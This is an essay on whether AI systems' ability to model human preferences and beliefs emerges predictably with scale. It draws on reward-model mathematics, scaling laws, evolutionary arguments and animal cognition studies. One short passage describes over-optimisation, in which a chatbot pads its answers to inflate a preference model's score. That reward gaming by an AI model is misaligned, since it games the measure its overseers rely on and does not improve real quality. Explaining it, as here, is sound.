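# Whether the Modelling of Human Preferences and Other Social Abilities Emerges Predictably with Scale

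## What does it mean to model preferences, and what would make the ability predictable?

Large neural networks trained on text learned language far more easily than most people had expected. Some researchers now suspect that such networks will also easily learn other abilities that evolved in humans, such as modelling what other people prefer. If they are right, AI systems should come to model human preferences as a by-product of growing larger, and developers should be able to predict this.

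Preference modelling means predicting which of several outcomes or answers a person or group would prefer. In practice the term covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

### Four abilities and a birthday present

Nora is choosing a birthday present for her brother Tom. She could buy the one that a shop's customers rated highest, but the ratings reflect those customers' preferences and include no information about Tom's. Engineers train networks to do something similar when they want to score a chatbot's possible answers.

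Nora could also consider what Tom believes. He has wanted a certain fountain pen for months but thinks the shop has none left, because he was away when the new delivery came. So he will not buy one this week, although he could. To predict this, Nora has to distinguish what the shop has in stock from what Tom thinks it has.

Nora might also try to predict which Tom would take if offered a choice between the pen and a good bottle of whisky. She may get this right by thinking about his mind, or by looking only at his past choices, if he took the whisky on each of the last five occasions. Behaviour simulation, the use of a model to predict how real people answer, choose or act, can work in either way, and a correct prediction does not show which one the model used.

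Nora also wants Tom to have the pen. A salesman with a lot of unsold whisky could rank the presents, track Tom's beliefs and predict his choice at least as well as she can, but use those abilities to sell the whisky.

### Beliefs, wants and goodwill

Psychologists discuss much of this as theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

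The standard test of belief tracking is the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that another person moved without their knowledge. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. The right answer is that Sally will look in the basket when she returns. The psychologist Leslie (2000) points out that reaching this answer takes both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Without the desire, she would have no reason to look anywhere, and a child who ignored her belief would predict the box. The belief has to be false for the test to work, because if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by naming its location without thinking about Sally.

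Children can model desires years before they can model beliefs. In *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997), an adult tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of 159 children aged 14 or 18 months, showing pleasure at one food and disgust at the other. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some. For about half of the children, she had enjoyed the broccoli, which the experimenters expected the children to like less. The 14-month-olds gave her whichever food they themselves preferred, while the 18-month-olds gave her the one she had enjoyed, even when their own taste differed. Repacholi and Gopnik say that children explain and predict behaviour from beliefs as well as desires by about age four. This gap is a reason not to assume that the two abilities emerge together in a neural network.

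Goodwill is separate from the ability to model preferences. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a man struggling to get some bananas, then had her choose between a photograph of a solution and one of something else. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. They then filmed the same problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with an acquaintance they called Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. This time she chose between a solution and a failure or mishap, such as the man lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. Sarah chose the solution on all eight trials for Keith and on two of eight for Bill.

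Sixteen trials with one animal are limited evidence. Premack and Woodruff themselves noted that Sarah might have thought Bill less competent, in which case her choices were predictions rather than wishes, and that she might have liked some pictures better than others. They partly controlled for her taste in pictures in a later round with Bill alone, where she chose a bad outcome on ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten fitted the problem in the film. Whatever Sarah was thinking, their distinction between "what would he do?", "what should he do?" and "what would I like to see him do?" still holds. An animal or a machine could be good at predicting what a person would do and still want a bad outcome for that person.

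### How comparisons become scores

Scoring answers as human raters do is the only one of the four abilities with an exact mathematical form. A preference model is a network trained on human comparisons to give each answer a score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, uses "preference model" and "reward model" interchangeably, as do most engineers. Engineers usually build a preference model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which produces the next word, with a layer that produces a single number.

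Raters do not supply numbers, though. They supply verdicts of the form "A is better than B". The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2. The gap is 1, and its sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

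Training works backwards from the raters' choices to the rewards. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the answer the rater chose. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty. If raters choose A over B 73 times in 100, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

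The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Answers that score 3 and 2 get the same prediction as answers that score 103 and 102, so a score of 3 shows that an answer is more likely to be preferred than one that scores 2, but not that it is good.

The formula also makes some false assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. The formula has no outcome for two answers being equally good. It assumes transitivity, so if A beats B by a gap of 1 and B beats C by a gap of 1, then A must beat C by a gap of 2, which means winning 88% of the time, whatever raters do when they compare A and C directly. And it reduces every quality to one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer and a helpful but risky one have to be scored on the same scale.

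A related problem matters more for Tom. Suppose half of the shop's customers love pens and dislike whisky, and the other half love whisky and dislike pens. The best single gap between pen and whisky is then 0, just as it would be if no customer cared either way. A preference model that has learned the crowd's verdicts perfectly may therefore be no use to someone buying for one man.

### Scale, loss and emergence

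Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. Developers often increase all three together, but an ability may improve with one and not another, so anyone who claims that preference modelling "improves with scale" needs to say which they mean.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69.

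A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measure of performance to scale. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as a function of data size, model size and the number of training steps, and notes that it is often a power law. With a power law, each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. In an invented example, a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. The factor is 0.9, so the forecast for a fourth model, ten times larger again, is about 2.19. Real formulas usually add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The mathematics does not guarantee that the forecast will be right, because a scaling law is a pattern observed over some range of scales and every forecast extends it beyond that range.

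An ability is emergent here if smaller models perform near chance on tests of it, larger models have it, and nobody predicted this from the smaller models. A sharp rise at a point that someone had correctly predicted would not count. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported suddenness comes from the models and how much comes from the tests.

Post-training follows pretraining and consists of further training on instructions, human comparisons or rewarded tasks. A preference model usually supplies the rewards at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A forecast based only on the size of the pretraining run now leaves out a good part of what makes the finished system capable.

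### Three grades of predictability

Calling an ability "predictable" can mean that we can predict that it will appear given enough scale, at what scale it will appear, or how good and robust it will be. A robust ability holds up when the wording changes, when the people are unlike those in the training data, or when another system is trying to exploit its errors. Each of these is harder to predict than the last, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Even an accurate forecast of what a system can do would not tell us whether it will use the ability on anyone's behalf, as Nora would and the salesman would not.

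The argument from evolution supports at most the claim that the ability will appear. If natural selection found a way to model what others want, then such a way exists and is perhaps not hard to find, but we can't infer from this how many parameters a model would need.

Machine learning research offers mixed evidence on whether the timing of an ability can be predicted. Developers can forecast the overall loss before training begins, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that abrupt transitions during learning make this kind of extrapolation fail for individual capabilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities arrived sharply even on a continuous measure, the probability that a model gives to the correct token. It also found that the time of arrival varies at random with the seed, the random numbers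 that set a network's starting parameters, so two networks of the same size, trained on the same text, may acquire an ability at different points. In that case, a forecast should give a range or a probability rather than a single threshold of scale.

Such a prediction would still be useful. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to provide it for one case, the induction head, with a forecast for each training run, error intervals, and predictions registered before the data came in. An induction head is a small mechanism that lets a network continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Predicting when it will form is still far from predicting when a network will be able to work out that Tom has given up on the pen.

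Quality is even harder to predict, partly because of post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared pretrained models with the level that post-trained models reach using the same amount of computation. The pretrained models were already close to that level on tests that rely on knowledge, but fell well short of it on mathematics and following instructions. The size of the pretraining run therefore predicts the finished system's quality fairly well for some abilities and poorly for others, and we can only find out which group preference modelling belongs to by measuring it.

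A preference model can be accurate on average without being robust. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that preference models tend to score longer answers higher. This may reduce accuracy only slightly in a test on ordinary answers, since longer answers often contain more of what the rater wanted. But a chatbot trained to maximise the score can raise it by padding its answers. This is called over-optimisation, which means pushing a preference model's score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. A forecast of accuracy on ordinary answers would not predict this problem.

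Preference modelling does not scale the same way for every kind of preference. Wang and colleagues found that their preference models improved with scale on tests with well-defined answers, though on some of these only the larger models improved. They found no clear trend on tests of subjective preference, which most resemble choosing a present.

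## Does the evolution of social abilities show that they are easy to develop?

Kaj Sotala made the argument from evolution in 2023, while discussing what he called the preference fulfilment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, people who care about someone simulate that person's mind, predict what he or she would want, and value that outcome for its own sake. Sotala thinks that the simulation makes up most of the machinery needed for this, and that social animals need it whether or not they care about each other. Two people carrying a table usually take the sensible ends without speaking, because each can guess what the other would prefer. A servant who hates his master must still predict what the master wants in order to avoid punishment. The simulation is already a form of preference modelling, even without the additional step of caring.

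When a critic doubted that AI systems would acquire any of this by default, Sotala pointed to the unexpected ease with which networks had learned language. Perhaps most cognitive abilities are easy or natural to develop in the same way, he suggested, and perhaps that is why evolution managed to find them. For preference modelling, the argument runs:

1. Evolution produced the ability to model what others want.
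2. Evolution tends to produce abilities that are easy or natural to develop.
3. So the ability to model what others want is probably easy or natural to develop.

Sotala qualified nearly every step with a "maybe" or a "might". He called the idea an intuition, admitted that he did not know which architecture and rewards would produce the ability in a machine, and hoped only to suggest where an answer might lie. The argument falls short of a proof, but he did not offer it as one, so it should be judged by how much evidence it provides.

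That depends on what "easy" means for a process without aims. Natural selection keeps the variants that leave more offspring, so it will usually produce a complicated ability only if mutations supply the steps and most of those steps themselves increase reproduction. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined whether the evolution of human-level intelligence shows that it is easy to develop, and defined both "easy" and "hard". If intelligence is easy, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. If it is hard, no such path exists and evolution needs extraordinary luck. In their example of a hard case, intelligent life evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

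The evolution of social abilities seems to put an upper limit on how difficult they can be for engineers to develop, because engineers, unlike blind mutation, can plan and use theory. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, points out that these advantages have let humans achieve supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did. But the limit is only informative if Earth is a typical planet.

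### Why our own case counts for so little

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where observers evolved. Every civilisation that exists, including ours, will look back on a history in which intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most living planets or on one planet in 10^1000.

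Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, most civilisations would have no bats or dolphins to study, so their existence on Earth is good evidence that sonar is not very hard to evolve. We can't reason in the same way about the intelligence of our own ancestors, because we would not be here to consider the question if it had not evolved.

Theory of mind, like intelligence but unlike sonar, may be something a civilisation needs before it can ask how minds evolved. If so, the selection effect applies to it too, and the human case is almost no evidence of how easy it is to develop. If a scientific civilisation could do without it, the human case is some evidence that it is easy. It seems more plausible that theory of mind is necessary. The people who ask how minds evolved had teachers, argue with colleagues and rely on what strangers wrote down, and it is difficult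 to see how they could do this without some grasp of what others know and want, though perhaps a species of solitary geniuses could work out the theory of evolution without it. Assuming that it is necessary is also safer for anyone testing Sotala's argument.

### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists, which complicates the question. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles for such reasoning.

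Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence that, other things equal, favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. A woman who knows this setup discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

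With self-sampling alone, she starts at even odds. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, while on tails only 1% of people are. Her room number is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, so she should be about 99% confident of heads. If she also accepts self-indication, then before she learns her room number she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

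The same reasoning applies to planets instead of rooms. With self-sampling, and evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether it is easy or hard to evolve, so our existence doesn't change the odds. With self-indication, there would be far more observers if intelligence were easy to evolve, and our existence raises the odds that it is easy by the same factor. In Shulman and Bostrom's example this factor is about 10^1000, so someone who accepts self-indication should still bet heavily on easy intelligence even if all the biological evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one.

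Self-indication therefore largely restores the argument from evolution. But it favours hypotheses on which more observers are in a situation like ours, and we live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, most observers would live on younger planets. We also see no aliens, and if they were common, they might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved. These facts suggest that intelligence is moderately difficult to evolve, typically taking billions of years but appearing fairly often.

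Self-indication rescues the argument from evolution, but anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must conclude that such a universe is certain. Some philosophers accept this. Others are understandably suspicious of a principle that leads to such strong conclusions about the universe from almost no observations. Anyone who relies on self-sampling instead has to support the argument with the details of evolutionary history, especially in animals outside our own line of descent.

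### How a second lineage changes the odds

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, matters so much to the argument because the selection effect covers only our own ancestors. Given that we are here, our line must have evolved whatever abilities a civilisation needs, but our existence does not guarantee that ravens evolved them too.

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50% probability that theory of mind is easy to develop and a 50% probability that it is hard, and that a civilisation needs the ability. Under self-sampling, we have a 100% chance of finding it among our own ancestors in either case. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 100/100 leaves them unchanged.

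Now suppose we examine a lineage that split from ours before either had the ability, and that such a lineage has a 40% chance of acquiring the ability if it is easy to develop and a 1% chance if it is hard. If we find that the lineage has the ability, the probability that it is easy to develop rises from 50% to about 98%, or odds of 40 to 1.

A survey of the animal kingdom should count failures as well as successes. Each lineage that had as much use for the ability but never acquired it multiplies the odds by 60/99, or about 0.61. One such failure reduces odds of 40 to 1 to about 24 to 1, and seven or eight would make them roughly even.

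A greater problem is that nobody can observe theory of mind directly. An animal that passes a test for it may have used a simpler method. Suppose an animal with the ability passes 80% of the time, and one without it passes 30% of the time by following a rule about behaviour. The chance of a pass is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 if the ability is easy to develop, and 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.31 if it is hard. A pass raises the probability of "easy" only to about 62%, so the second lineage loses nearly all of its value as evidence, even though the test was not a bad one. How far convergence supports Sotala's argument therefore depends a great deal on how well experimenters have excluded simpler methods.

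### Ravens and jays

Ravens, crows and jays are good candidates for a second lineage that evolved social abilities. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of these birds and humans to about 300 million years ago. Many of the birds hide food, which other birds try to steal, so they benefit from knowing what a potential thief has seen.

Experimenters have long known that ravens behave differently when another bird is watching. But a watching bird has a visible head and eyes, and a raven hiding food may simply have learned to be careful when a head points its way. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes an experiment designed to remove this cue. Ravens hid food in a room separated from another raven's by windows with covers. When the covers were open and the other raven could look in, the birds finished hiding their food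 faster and returned less often to improve the hiding places. When the covers were closed, they took their time, even though they could hear the other raven.

The experimenters then taught each bird to look through a small peephole in a cover, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and go there to find it. In the test they closed the windows, opened one peephole, and played recorded raven sounds from a hidden loudspeaker. No other raven was there, so the birds had no gaze to read, and they had never hidden food near an open peephole. They still behaved much as if a raven were watching, hiding their food faster and making fewer improvements to the hiding places than when the windows and peepholes were closed.

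This clever design makes the gaze explanation hard to maintain. But only nine birds took part in the test, after a tenth was too frightened of the peepholes. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and open-window conditions, but with so few birds this is weak evidence that the ravens behaved the same way in both, especially since the difference in hiding time was close to significant. The birds as a group also did not hide their food on the side of the room that the open peephole did not cover, so they may have known that someone could be looking without working out what that someone could see. At most, the experiment shows that ravens understand seeing. A raven that understands seeing may still not know that another raven can hold a false belief or prefer one food to another.

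Another explanation involves no mental states. When another bird has watched a scrub-jay hide food, the scrub-jay often moves it later, in private. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, built a computer model in which stress produces this pattern. Stress makes the simulated birds more inclined to hide food and more prone to memory errors, and none of them reasons about thieves. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested the idea by exposing scrub-jays to actual theft, and rejected it. Bugnyar and colleagues add that stress should have made their ravens return to the food more often when observed, but the ravens returned less often. This evidence counts against the stress model, although the model did show that something much simpler could produce a wide range of apparently shrewd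 behaviour.

The most relevant work on preference modelling is on Eurasian jays. Experimenters can change what a jay wants by feeding it one food until it prefers another. Bugnyar and colleagues cite experiments by Ostojić and others in which jays predicted which food their mates would now prefer, but only if they had seen what the mates had eaten. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* extended this to thieves, and reported that both Eurasian jays and California scrub-jays change how they protect their food depending on what an observing bird currently wants. If that held up, it would be close to what Sotala's argument needs, which is preference modelling in a lineage very far from ours.

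The evidence that jays model preferences has not held up well. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021), by a later team that included Ostojić, tested whether the jays respond to a watching bird's desire and to its view of the scene, and found little evidence that they do. *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021), a commentary, says the jays failed to take into account either the point of view or the desire of other jays. This does not directly overturn the finding about mates, since feeding a partner is a different situation from outwitting a thief, but it leaves the evidence for preference modelling in birds weaker than the evidence that ravens understand seeing.

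### Apes and dogs

In the best-known animal experiment on false beliefs, *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016), chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched videos while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. In one video, a person in a gorilla suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. After the man leaves, the attacker moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man then returns and walks towards the middle. The experiment tested which haystack the apes expected him to search, although they knew that both were empty. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, reports that about 40 apes took part, a quarter of them looked at neither haystack, and most of the remaining 29 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to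 find his attacker.

The apes could also have succeeded by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues discussed this possibility, and Bugnyar notes that it affects every test of this kind, including those with infants. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment designed to exclude it. The researchers gave 47 apes experience with a cloth barrier, which was opaque for some and see-through at close range for others, though the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which a man hid behind the barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. Apes that had looked through the cloth should conclude that the man saw everything, while those that had experienced the opaque cloth should expect him to search in the object's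 original place.

The two groups did not differ in where the apes looked first, which was the measure Bugnyar described for the 2016 study. In the opaque group, seven of 13 apes looked first at the old place, about what would be expected by chance. In an analysis of 30 apes, total looking time did differ between the groups as Kano and colleagues had predicted. An earlier study with infants had used both measures, and Kano and colleagues note that looking time seems to give more consistent patterns. Still, the effect appeared on only one of the two measures and in a small group of apes, so it needs to be replicated.

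Researchers have had serious trouble replicating the infant test on which the ape videos were modelled. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds, with two of the original authors taking part. Of the 49 children who met the criteria for inclusion, 22 looked first to the correct side. The children did little better in a practice trial that involved no false belief, where 49 of 90 anticipated correctly. The films don't seem to make toddlers predict reliably, so they can't show whether toddlers understand beliefs. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* had also failed to reproduce the result in two experiments with young children. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk,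 Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a much larger collaboration, used a simpler contrast between an agent who knows something and one who does not. The 703 adults clearly looked differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers did not show the difference the researchers had predicted.

None of this refutes the ape studies. Their videos showed fights and thefts, which may hold apes' attention better than a puppet with a ball, and *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reached a similar conclusion without relying on anticipatory looks. The same paper reports that earlier tests had repeatedly failed to show that apes understand false beliefs, while other experiments showed that apes can use someone's emotional expression to infer which food that individual prefers. The evidence that apes understand desires is therefore firmer than the evidence that they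 understand beliefs, much as children understood another person's taste for broccoli years before they passed false-belief tasks.

Even strong evidence from apes can't substitute for evidence from a separate lineage. Bugnyar suggests that elements of belief attribution may go back to the last common ancestor of humans and orangutans. If so, apes and humans inherited the ability from a single origin in our own line of descent, where the selection effect applies in full. Apes do show that some theory of mind is possible without language or a human-sized brain.

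Dogs would be a more useful case, since their line separated from ours long before there were apes and people have bred them for life with humans. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gave them a test based on the same principle as Kano and colleagues' barrier, and found that they did not use their own experience of the barrier to infer what others could see. This is some evidence, but not much, against theory of mind being easy to develop. Kano and colleagues recall that chimpanzees also failed tests of this kind when they had to beg from a person in a visor, but passed one when they could steal food from a competitor, so the dogs may have lacked a good enough reason to try.

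### What a second lineage leaves open

Even if better experiments proved that ravens, like humans, model other minds, this might not show that the ability is easy to develop. Ravens and humans share a common ancestor, and the evolution of that ancestor may have been a matter of luck.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this point even to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. That ancestor already had a nervous system, and nervous systems evolved only once on Earth. Nervous systems may have been extremely unlikely to evolve, or this ancestor's may have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes show how that could happen. They evolved in many lineages and differ widely in structure, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had, so they are not wholly independent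 inventions.

The worked example can take this in if we split "hard" in two. On one version, the ability is hard for any descendant of the common ancestor. On the other, the ancestor was a stroke of luck and everything after it was easy. Using the same invented chances as before, and assuming that we are certain about the ravens:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that ravens acquire the ability | Probability after |
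|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 50% | 40% | 66% |
| Lucky ancestor, easy afterwards | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| Hard even after that ancestor | 25% | 1% | 1% |

The evidence from ravens nearly rules out the hypothesis that the ability is hard to develop even from a good nervous system. It doesn't change the odds of "easy throughout" against "lucky ancestor", which remain two to one. Shulman argues that very early luck should worry engineers less, because they have computers and don't need to reinvent the first animals. That helps only if artificial networks already have whatever made the ability easy to evolve from the ancestor's nervous system, and we can't learn whether they do from convergence among animals.

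A raven's skill might also be too specialized to develop into the human ability. Shulman and Bostrom compare animal intelligence with chess programs, which beat humans at chess but are of little use for anything else. Ravens may have a narrow mechanism for guarding food that, however much it was enlarged, would not let them work out that a person has given up on something. If so, the fact that it evolved easily is little evidence about the human ability.

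Human-level social ability has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, but this is weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve than it seems. Humans drove many species to extinction and occupied the niche that a second clever toolmaker would have needed. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most species that reach it will find that they are the only one, even when the final steps are easy.

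The timing of evolution also provides evidence. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open several locks in a row, some of which would normally take far longer than an hour, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In the successful cases, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about that much time tends to be left at the end. The Earth will probably stay habitable for somewhat more than another billion years, so if evolution had to pass a series of very improbable steps, they should be roughly a billion years apart, and there can't have been many. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have produced it as early as ours did.

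Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. That is probably too little time for more than one very improbable evolutionary step, so human theory of mind may have required one such step after the split, but probably not a long series of them.

Even if all these doubts were resolved, "easy" would still mean easy for evolution, which had a vast number of animals and a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the process. About 10^19 insects are alive at any moment. Assuming each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, and adding a generous allowance for other animals, they estimate a total of about 10^25 neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to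 be. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16.

Engineers would not have to copy evolution so closely. Much of natural selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites, and it never selected for intelligence alone. A search aimed at one ability could skip most of the selection for other traits, and training a network by adjusting its parameters is a different kind of search. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a more efficient evolutionary search would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a reduction of 5, even their lowest estimate would have required ten billion of those supercomputers.

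## Does the argument carry over from animals to trained networks?

Kaj Sotala infers what a trained network will find from what evolution found, which assumes that the two processes are alike in the relevant ways. But training differs from evolution in what it searches for, what it rewards, and what it gives the learner to learn from. Some of these differences make social abilities easier for networks to acquire than they were for animals, and some make them harder.

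### Searching genomes and searching weights

Natural selection searches among genomes, whereas training searches among possible settings of a network's weights (its parameters). A genome contains instructions for building an animal, which then has to learn for itself, and most of what it learns is lost when it dies. After each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, and adjusts all the weights at once. Evolution relies on random mutations, and it takes an animal's whole life to test whether one is an improvement.

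Social abilities are easier for networks to acquire than for animals to evolve, because a larger brain needs more food at every step of its evolution, while a network only needs small changes that lower its error. But hundreds of millions of years of selection have prepared a newborn animal's brain for the world it will live in, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. If selection put anything into the genome that makes other minds easier to learn about, a network must learn it from the data or do without it.

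Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that differences like these make evolution useless as a guide to AI. He was discussing the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did when they left other apes behind. Pope argues that humans made this leap because culture let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so he doesn't expect AI to make the same leap. He concludes that we have no reason to mention evolution when we forecast AI if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary event and AI development lacks that mechanism. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and whose accidents are therefore no guide for other car makers.

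*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that hardly any historical comparison would meet this standard. If the firm with the landmines had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing about car makers. The reply adds that if human civilisation had developed through millions of years of steady gains, we would surely expect something different from AI, so the actual history must be some evidence.

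Pope and his critic were arguing about sudden jumps in capability, but Pope's rule also applies to Sotala's argument. To dismiss that argument with it, we would need to know why evolution produced the modelling of other minds and show that the cause is absent from training. Nobody understands the cause well enough to do this, so the critic is right that the evolutionary evidence still has some weight. Pope still has a point, because direct observation and a mechanism we understand are both much better guides than a resemblance. Where we can observe whether networks acquire a social ability, the result should count for far more than evidence from ravens.

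### Survival and prediction

A raven that misjudges what a rival has seen may lose its food. Selection favours social abilities only through consequences of this kind, which are infrequent and depend heavily on luck. A language model in training receives a correction for every token it predicts, including a vast number that depend on what somebody in the text wants or believes. It also doesn't need the extra food or longer development that a social ability can require in an animal.

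Such frequent feedback makes learning easier, but that includes learning shortcuts. Training reinforces whatever lowers the error, so a network that has seen many stories about Sally and her marble can predict the end of the next one from its wording, without keeping track of what Sally believes. Animals use rules of thumb too, but a raven's rivals can learn to exploit its rules, while the text a network learns from doesn't change in response to the network's shortcuts. We should therefore expect networks to pass tests of social ability sooner than the evolution of those abilities in animals would suggest, and be slower to believe that a pass means what it would mean in an animal.

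### Do children inherit theory of mind or learn it?

A young raven can watch what other ravens do, and a human child can also listen to people talk about what they want, think and mistakenly believe. A language model has only what people say, but far more of it than any child hears. Whether learning from language alone puts the model at a disadvantage depends on where human theory of mind comes from.

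The psychologist Heyes argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that theory of mind, which she calls "mindreading", comes mostly from culture. She compares it with reading print. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced genes for reading it, yet reading has specialised brain areas and is linked to dyslexia, which is heritable. These features therefore can't show that an ability is innate, although other psychologists have taken specialised brain areas and the link with a heritable condition such as autism as signs that theory of mind is.

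Heyes does think that humans inherit a "starter kit". Compared with our primate ancestors, we are more tolerant of one another and respond more strongly to social rewards. Newborn babies turn their heads further to follow a face-like pattern of blobs than the same pattern upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than similar artificial sounds. We also probably learn associations faster than other apes, and we have more working memory and self-control. In her view, these modest advantages lead children to pay attention to people who already understand minds, and those people teach them the rest through conversation and stories.

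Her most striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people developed a new sign language within living memory. Those who learned it when it was new and had very few signs for mental states were less likely to pass a false-belief test than those who learned it later, when it had more, even though the earlier learners were about ten years older. If children worked out other minds by introspection, or by forming hypotheses and testing them against what people do, the extra years should have helped. The earlier learners may have been held back by a poorer language in general rather than by the lack of mental terms in particular, but in either case ten more years of watching people didn't make up for it.

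Heyes also cites a study of five-year-old twins, in which identical twins were no more alike in their mindreading than fraternal twins. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because twin studies measure how far genes explain the differences between people, and would miss the effect of genes that everybody has. For example, genes give nearly all of us two legs, but they explain very little of the variation in how many legs people have.

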